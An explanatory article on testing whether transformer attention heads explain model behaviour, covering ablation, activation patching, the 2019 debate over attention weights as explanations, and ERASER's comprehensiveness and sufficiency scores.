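# Testing whether an attention head explains a model's behaviour: the criteria and the ablation studies

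## What an attention head does and how it can be intervened on

An attention head is one of the units that work side by side in each attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It carries information from some words in a text to others. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, and larger models have thousands of heads. For every word it processes, a head computes attention weights, which are numbers that add up to 1 and divide the head's attention among the words so far. Drawings of these weights as lines between words often look like explanations of the model's behaviour.

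Given prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small nearly always gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in the model's later layers that attend from the final word to "Mary". Such a head explains the answer only if it passes on something that favours "Mary" over "John" and the model's answer depends on that contribution. A drawing of the head's attention doesn't establish either condition. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers, after a dispute over what attention weights explain, turned to intervention, in which they change a head while the model runs and observe the effect on the output.

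### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most layers have an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an output from the vectors it receives and adds it to them instead of overwriting them.

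*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. If a model has only attention layers, as in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the sum contains only embeddings and head outputs. A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities.

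The last step is a matrix multiplication, so it can act on each term of the sum separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward part and one for the embedding. A researcher can then read off how much a given head adds directly to the score of "Mary". However, models also rescale the stream before it enters each part and again before the last matrix, so the terms add up exactly only if the researcher treats that scale as fixed.

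### Inside one head

At each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

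Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The second formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

$$\mathrm{Att}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

This last vector is the head's output, the only thing the rest of the model receives from the head. Elhage and colleagues stress that two separate operations produce it. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values and the output projection determine what information it moves from them. A plot of attention weights shows only the first operation.

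The omission can matter a great deal. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to a start-of-text marker that has no content of its own. The paper also examines one head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends mostly to the start marker. Of the value vectors plotted for this head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head adds very little to the stream when nearly all its attention goes to the marker. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a head as inactive if the average length of its output vectors falls below, for example, a tenth of the average for its layer.

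### Removing a head with a mask

The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch on each term of this sum:

$$\text{attention output}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

$H$ is the number of heads in the layer and $\xi_h$ is the mask of head $h$. When every mask is 1, this is the ordinary model. If a layer has three heads that write the vectors (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 3), the layer adds their sum, (1, 4). Setting the middle head's mask to 0 makes the layer add (2, 3) instead, as if that head did not exist. The other two heads write the same vectors as before, because the middle head's output is not part of their input. Later layers do receive the changed sum as part of their input, so they may compute something different.

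Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used nearly the same switch, but let it take values between 0 and 1 and learned its setting in further training. The learned values ended up close to 0 or 1, so at test time their model also had some heads present and others removed.

Zero is only one possible substitute. Write $r_h$ for whatever takes the head's place, and each term of the sum becomes

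$$\xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x) + (1 - \xi_h)\, r_h$$

The intervention is an ablation if $r_h$ carries no information about the current input, for instance because it is zero or an average over many texts. It is activation patching if $r_h$ is the same head's output on another prompt. Some writers call both patching, but they are used to answer somewhat different questions.

### Logit difference

Measuring the effect of an intervention requires a number that represents the behaviour. For the prompt about Mary and John, researchers usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

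*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for preferring the logit difference. First, a component that only makes names in general more likely raises both names' logits, and the subtraction cancels this effect. Second, because components add to the residual stream, each adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same addition can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

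The following numbers are invented for illustration. The model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5, a logit difference of 3.5. At the final token, one head puts a weight of 0.60 on "Mary", 0.05 on each of the two occurrences of "John", and the remaining 0.30 on the other eleven tokens. If the head attended only to "Mary", its output would add 4.0 to the logit difference, and if it attended only to "John", its output would subtract 4.0. Attention to the other tokens has no effect on the difference. The head therefore contributes 0.60 × 4.0 − 0.10 × 4.0 = 2.0, and the rest of the model contributes 1.5.

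### One weight, a whole pattern or the output

A researcher can interfere with this head at different points. The table assumes that no other component reacts.

| Intervention at the final token | The head's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| Block the one weight on "Mary" | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Make the whole pattern uniform (1/14 per token) | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Set the head's output to zero | 0 | 1.5 |
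| Patch in the output from a prompt where the answer is "John" | −2.0 | −0.5 |

In this example, blocking one weight does more damage than removing the entire head. The usual way to block a weight is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. The combined weight on the two occurrences of "John" rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the head begins to promote the wrong name. The head also continues to move information about both names when its pattern is made uniform, and only replacing its output removes everything it was carrying.

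*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) compared these interventions on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In one task, Llama-3-8B saw ten labelled examples and then had to decide whether four letters followed a repeating pattern such as X H X H, so guessing would score 50%. The intact model scored 91.3%. Replacing the outputs of the 1% of its 1,024 heads that behaved most like induction heads with average outputs lowered accuracy to 59.7%. Blocking only those heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier lowered it to 65.3%. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it to 85.9%.

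Blocking the induction links alone produced 26.0 of the 31.6 points of damage, which is good evidence that these heads matter mostly because of those links. Some of the 26.0 points may have another cause, though, since the blocked heads also sent their attention elsewhere and may have written something unhelpful.

Researchers can also block attention across whole layers instead of in individual heads. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens in every head of several neighbouring layers at once. The probability of the model's original answer fell by up to 60%. This locates a route that the information takes but does not identify which heads carry it.

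Studies use the term "head ablation" differently, so it helps to check what each one changed. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it for setting a head's attention scores to minus infinity or to their mean. With mean scores, the head still passes on values from the current prompt, so this is an intervention on its attention pattern. If every score is minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and the result depends on how the code handles that case.

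Ablating a head can also change the attention patterns of later heads, because they compute their queries and keys from the altered stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes two procedures. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets everything after it compute as usual. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher first runs the intact model and records all attention patterns, then runs it again without the head while forcing every other head to use its recorded pattern.

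The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation can determine which effects an experiment detects. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified heads that mainly affect the queries of later heads, making them attend less to "John" and so more to "Mary". A full ablation would detect this effect, but a pattern-preserving one would largely miss it because the later heads would still attend to "Mary". In other cases the choice makes little difference, and *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from both methods.

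### Patching from another prompt

The last row of the table needs a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, change only the second occurrence of the repeated name. Here that gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". Suppose every component's contribution to the logit difference changes sign, so that the head now contributes −2.0 and the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −3.5.

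Zhang and Nanda then run the model three times: on the original prompt, saving its activations; on the altered prompt; and on the altered prompt again, with one component's output restored from the first run. Restoring the illustrative head moves the logit difference from −3.5 to +0.5. The logit differences for the two prompts are 7.0 apart, so the head restores 4.0 / 7.0, or 57%, of the behaviour. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from the altered prompt into the original, as in the table. The results from the two directions match in this simple example but often differ in real models.

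Patching moved the logit difference by 4.0, compared with 2.0 for ablation, because it replaced evidence for "Mary" with evidence for "John", whereas ablation only removed the evidence for "Mary". Patching is also more selective. Both prompts are English sentences about a shop that call for a name, and whatever the head contributes because of these shared features stays roughly the same after the patch. Ablation to zero removes that contribution too.

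### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept separate. They imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on, but marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The tool would help people tell when the model is right, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached them.

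Attention drawings can mislead in the same way without anyone designing them to. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names much as the helpful heads do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. A drawing of either head's attention, captioned "this head makes the model answer 'Mary'", would be plausible but wrong. The researchers identified the two heads by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence with unrelated names. The logit difference went up when they did this to either of the two.

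## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, researchers argued over whether a plot of attention weights explains a model's prediction. Three papers from that year proposed conditions for such an explanation and tested whether attention weights met them. The models they tested are now mostly of historical interest, but people repeat the arguments whenever someone offers a head's attention pattern as the reason for an answer.

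Most of the models were recurrent text classifiers, a type that transformers have since largely replaced. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries information along as it goes. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions. For each position $t$ it produces a vector $h_t$, which can hold information about any word in the text, not only word $t$. A single attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$ and averages the vectors with these weights. The classifier then turns the average into a probability. With two classes, and leaving out a constant, the calculation is

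$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\Big), \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The number $z_t$ is the score the text would get if all the attention went to position $t$. The final score is therefore a weighted average of these numbers, which explains much of what the experiments found.

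### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with two others, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out means deleting a word, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. For each text, they ranked the words by each measure and used Kendall's τ to compare the attention ranking with the other two. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

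On film reviews from IMDB, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 69% of word pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. The lowest average was 0.08, in a task that separates posts about baseball from posts about hockey, and the highest was 0.47, in a task that detects diabetes from hospital notes. Leave-one-out gave similar results.

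Jain and Wallace also replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately. The average τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because the recurrent network mixed words before the attention layer. The weight on position $t$ applies to a vector $h_t$ that may contain little information about word $t$. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggest that this happens because nothing in a classification task rewards the network for keeping that information in $h_t$. They added training terms that keep each vector closer to its own word, and report that the weights then became more credible as explanations.

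Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed Jain and Wallace's conclusions but found the correlation experiment convincing. The experiment's weakness is that gradients and leave-one-out may also be wrong about what matters. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but replied that the two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Such agreement may not extend to other measures. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that Neely and colleagues later found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Neely and colleagues also objected to using agreement as a test at all, because it presupposes that one of the measures is nearly ideal. Without that assumption, a low τ between two rankings does not show which one misdescribes the model.

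### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's other condition was that if a model's attention weights explain its prediction, different weights should give a different prediction. Otherwise, the different weights would be just as good an explanation. Testing this condition does not require a second measure of importance.

They first tested this by keeping every vector $h_t$ fixed, randomly shuffling the attention weights across positions 100 times, and taking the median change in the output. In one example, the model gave a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights highlighted "waste", but shuffling them changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

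They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between the weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69, when the two put weight on none of the same words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was near the maximum. In the film review, the new weights shifted attention from "waste" to other words, notably "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

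The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose the recurrent network has carried the evidence from "waste" along the sentence, so the vectors at "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6. Moving all the attention from one to the other then leaves the probability at 0.01. Even without such copying, many different sets of weights can give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that an average IMDB review has 179 tokens. Its weights must add up to 1, which leaves 178 free numbers, and keeping the same score fixes only one of them.

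The diabetes task was an exception. When the model detected diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction greatly, and the search failed to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words in those notes carry nearly all the evidence. The outcome of the test thus depends on how many words carry the evidence, as well as on what the attention layer does.

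Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two objections. First, the attention layer learned to compute its weights together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Second, the existence of alternative weights does not make the original ones wrong, because attention may offer one of several possible explanations. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their weights, but maintained that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

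The objection about free-standing weights matters more for claims about what attention layers can learn than for claims about the model at hand. Jain and Wallace changed only the weights, so the swap is a valid intervention. It refutes the claim that the model would have classified the review differently if it had attended elsewhere, but not the weaker claim that the model took its evidence from the position of "waste". If the model put nearly all its attention there, the score of −4.6 did reach the classifier through that position, although "was" could have supplied it equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg later traced the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what makes an explanation faithful.

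### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding criterion. They required the weights to identify important inputs to the attention layer, whatever those vectors contained, rather than important words in the text. To test this, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the classifier again. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

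In the notation above, let $m$ be the original score. Removing position $i$ in this way changes the score by

$$\Delta = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(m - z_i)$$

The effect of removing a position depends on its weight and on how far its score lies from the weighted average. If three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, the average is 1.98, and removing the first sentence lowers it only to 1.96. With the same weights but scores of 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, the average is 0.5, and removing the first sentence lowers it to −1.0, which reverses the decision.

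Serrano and Smith's main model was a hierarchical network that first combines words into sentences and then attends over the sentences. They trained it to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In 7.6% to 12.2% of test texts, depending on the dataset, removing the largest attention weight changed the model's decision but removing a random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so large weights carried some information about importance. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though the model usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

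One explanation is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed weights from the largest down until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random order and two others, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. Ordering by attention weight usually took fewer removals than the random order, but ordering by gradient often took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixes neighbouring words or sentences, the texts on which the gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

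Serrano and Smith did not treat the gradient as the true ranking, and their argument doesn't need it to be. If removing a smaller set of weights reverses the decision, the top of the attention ranking was not the smallest set the decision depended on. In some of the models, at least half of the texts also kept their original label until nearly all the weights had been removed. In models without an encoder, where each vector represented only its own word, far fewer removals were enough to change the decision, and attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention was a better guide when less information had been mixed between words before it was applied.

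### Whether learned attention adds anything

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought some of the original datasets could not settle the question, because the models may not have needed attention on them. They trained versions of the LSTM that gave every position the same weight, and compared their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with those of models that learned their attention weights. The score for news articles was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform attention. For the sports posts, it was 0.942 with learned attention and 0.934 with uniform attention. They dropped both datasets, on the principle that attention cannot explain a prediction if the model doesn't need it.

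That principle is slightly too strong, because the uniform model learned its own encoder under the constraint. Its success shows that it is possible to classify news without learned attention, but a model that did learn attention may still depend on it. The test is more useful when replacing learned attention causes a large drop, such as the one from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, which shows that learned attention contributes something.

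They also trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights varied surprisingly little. On hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis they varied a lot, so it is less striking that Jain and Wallace found very different weights there. The seed comparison provides a baseline, but it cannot show whether the weights are faithful, because two models with different seeds may solve the task in different ways, and each one's weights might describe that model correctly.

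### Moving the weights to another model

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the LSTM's attention weights held information that was useful outside the LSTM by transferring them to a simpler classifier. This classifier processes each word separately, so it cannot move evidence between positions, and it averages the results using the weights it is given. It performed better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights on all four remaining datasets, and also better than with weights it learned itself.

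They then answered their own objection about free-standing weights by training an adversary. This is a complete second LSTM that learns to match the original's predictions while attending differently. For each text, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term is the distance between their predictions, and the second rewards a difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. The table gives F1 scores, with an adversary trained at $\lambda = 0.001$ in the last column.

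| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, with $\lambda = 0.001$, the adversary's attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, not far from the maximum, yet its F1 score was 0.905. On diabetes, the same setting gave a divergence of 0.646, but the F1 score fell to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate, although they found less freedom to change the weights than Jain and Wallace, who chose them separately for each text.

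In the simple model, however, the IMDB adversary's weights gave a score of only 0.700, well below the 0.863 from uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the relation between words and labels, which an adversary cannot easily imitate. That seems right, but it does not show that the original LSTM relied on the words it attended to. The adversary's encoder can carry evidence to whatever positions the adversary attends to, which the simple model cannot do. So the transfer test mainly shows whether the weights pick out words that are informative on their own, and weights based on a hand-written list of sentiment words might pass it too.

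Tutek and Šnajder tried the adversary experiment and drew few conclusions from it. An adversary that has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, may use similar patterns in the data, which limits how far its attention can diverge from the original's. A large divergence also does not show whether the adversary has found a misleading set of weights or another reasonable one. They also describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep their attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. A developer could use such training to hide a model's reliance on words that indicate gender, for example.

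### From recurrent classifiers to transformer heads

None of these experiments ablated an attention head. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 paper contains no head ablation, although Kadem and Zheng credit it with using that method to show that attention patterns are often causally important. Wiegreffe and Pinter intervened on the attention weights of LSTMs with a single attention layer. Serrano and Smith explicitly left open whether multi-head attention would behave differently.

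Some of these lessons also apply to transformers. The vector at a position soon contains information about other words, so a large weight on "waste" in a late layer need not mean that the head is using the word "waste". Other weights might also have given the same answer. However, an unchanged output shows less in a transformer than in the LSTMs, where all information about the text reached the classifier through one weighted average. A transformer also has other heads and the residual stream, so if changing one head's weights leaves the answer the same, that is little evidence about whether attention as a whole mattered. The head itself may also have contributed something that other heads could replace.

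In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran what amounts to an alternative-weights test on transformers. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They then replaced the heads' real patterns with the programs' output, starting with the best-matched heads, but kept the model's own values. Replacing a quarter of the patterns raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. When they gave heads a program of the wrong kind, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.

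Attention patterns clearly matter in these models when many change at once, though the 2019 shuffling results might have suggested otherwise. Wrong patterns also did more damage than setting the same heads' outputs to zero, as blocking the weight on "Mary" did in the earlier example. The 16% figure makes the programs look somewhat better than they are, because many of the heads replaced first attend mainly to the first token. In TinyLlama, one of the models, removing heads did no more harm than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

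Other recent work has found that attention weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest effects under ablation attend from every position to the first token, so a plot of their weights shows nothing about what they do. Conversely, in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), a head that normally attends to the answer in a passage still attended strongly to it when the model answered from memory instead of using the passage.

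*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) shows that an attention pattern can seem to explain a model's failures even when it is just as common in its successes. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, not to use a particular word, and examined 624 prompts on which it used the word anyway and 1,876 on which it obeyed. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures and 92.6% of the successes. The first figure alone would suggest that naming the word made the model more likely to use it, and the paper's first version did not include the comparison with the successes.

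An attention pattern can even predict a behaviour that it works against. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or met neither condition, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. How a model classified strings such as "))((", with equal numbers but the wrong order, showed which rule it had learned.

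Some models had heads whose attention tracked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the attention patterns were a good predictor of this behaviour. Li and colleagues then made all attention uniform. Models with one type of tracking head became worse at applying the rule, but models with the other type became better at it, which means that their attention had been interfering with the rule even though it predicted that they would follow it. On strings like those in training, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on such strings would have made the attention patterns seem to matter little.

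## The criteria written down: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and degrees of faithfulness

The researchers who argued over attention weights in 2019 each designed their own tests, so their results were hard to compare. In November of that year, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores that anyone could calculate for a text classifier. One measures how much a prediction changes after deleting the words that an explanation highlights, and the other measures the change after deleting all the other words. Researchers now test attention heads in much the same way, although heads differ from words in ways that affect what the scores mean.

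### Two scores for a highlighted text

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and checking claims against Wikipedia. In each dataset, people have marked the passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues call these passages rationales, and use the same word for whatever text an explanation method selects. Comparing a method's rationale with the human one measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they looked at the model's own predictions. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without it, and $p$ the probability of the class that the model chose for the full text. Then

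$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words that mattered should lower the probability of the model's prediction. Sufficiency measures how much that probability falls when the model is given only the rationale, so it should be low.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates comprehensiveness with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives it a 0.7 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose the highlighted words are "like" and "great", and the model gives those two words alone a probability of 0.6. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The two words alone nearly reproduce the model's original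 prediction, and without them it slightly favours "negative".

Many explanation methods rank all the words instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the scores. The table gives results for two datasets. In the second, the model reads pairs of sentences and decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The explanation method LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results.

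| Words ranked by | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the sentence pairs, the model's confidence fell more when it was given only the words with the most attention than when it was given random words. On the film reviews, the attention ranking was more plausible than LIME's, because it matched the human rationales better, but LIME's was more faithful, with better scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

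An explanation can also be faithful when the prediction is wrong. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) used *ferret*, a software library for such tests, to examine how a sentiment classifier handled "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier missed the sarcasm and gave the sentence a 0.92 probability of being positive. The explanation method SHAP attributed this prediction mostly to the two occurrences of "great", with an average comprehensiveness of 0.41 and sufficiency of 0.09. LIME did worse on both measures, scoring 0.01 and 0.53. One sentence is not enough to rank the methods, but SHAP's explanation helps show why the classifier was wrong.

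### The origin of the two conditions

DeYoung and colleagues credit the two ideas to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which had appeared a month earlier. Yu and colleagues studied systems in which one network selects words from a text and another predicts the label from those words alone. They required the selected words to predict the label as well as the full text does (sufficiency), and the remaining words to leave clearly more uncertainty about the label (comprehensiveness). The selection also had to be short and consist of consecutive words.

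Yu and colleagues needed comprehensiveness because the selecting network can otherwise pass the label to the predicting network in code. If the selecting network can work out the label, it can pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, and the predicting network can then infer the label from the word's position. The selection is short and sufficient but explains nothing. It fails on comprehensiveness because all the real evidence remains among the words left out. To enforce comprehensiveness, Yu and colleagues added a third network that predicts the label from the leftover words, and trained the selecting network to make those predictions inaccurate.

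ERASER's formulas compare one model's predictions on different versions of a text, so they need no extra networks and measure how much that model's prediction depends on the selected words. Claims about attention heads also concern what a model's prediction depends on. Yu and colleagues' conditions instead concern how much information the words contain about the true label.

### Where the scores can mislead

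Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both scores to passages that people had marked. They subtracted ERASER's sufficiency from 1, so that higher is better for both scores. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but annotators had marked only one. The marked words had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the model could make the same prediction from the other attack. The scores were reversed for a pair of sentences, one about a man who "sits" on a couch and the other about the man "laying" on it. Removing those two words changed the model's prediction, which gave a comprehensiveness of 0.999, but the two words alone had a sufficiency of 0.002.

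In a third case, the comment was harmless and the annotators had marked nothing. This empty rationale still had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text. Carton and colleagues therefore subtracted the empty text's sufficiency and then divided both scores by the difference between the model's probability on the full text and on an empty one, so an empty rationale scores 0.

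Hsia and colleagues raised a more basic problem, that a text with words missing is unlike the texts a model normally reads. They gave a classifier a detector for such texts and changed its output only when the detector found one. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, although the predictions and explanations for normal reviews stayed the same. A score can therefore change greatly when the only difference is how the model treats damaged text. Ordinary classifiers contain no such detector, so this does not show that their scores are wrong.

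An average can also hide the direction of an effect. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most highly weighted part of each input and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that part supported the prediction. In many cases it became more confident, and explanations based on raw attention were among the worst. When this happens, comprehensiveness is negative for that text, but positive scores on other texts can offset it in the average.

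### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

In April 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the existing tests by their underlying assumptions. They found three, each of which lets a researcher reject certain explanations. Their paper is an opinion piece about explanations of language models in general and contains no experiments.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary was meant to test for this. If an explanation can make predictions, as a decision tree can, it is also unfaithful wherever its predictions differ from the model's. The assumption is hard to apply because experiments cover only some inputs. For example, the small transformers that classified brackets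 agreed on strings like those in their training data but followed different rules.

Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. This counts against a method that explains two nearly identical inputs very differently when the output is the same. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights under this assumption. They add that such tests are difficult with language. A researcher can shift every pixel of an image by a tiny amount but cannot change a word that slightly.

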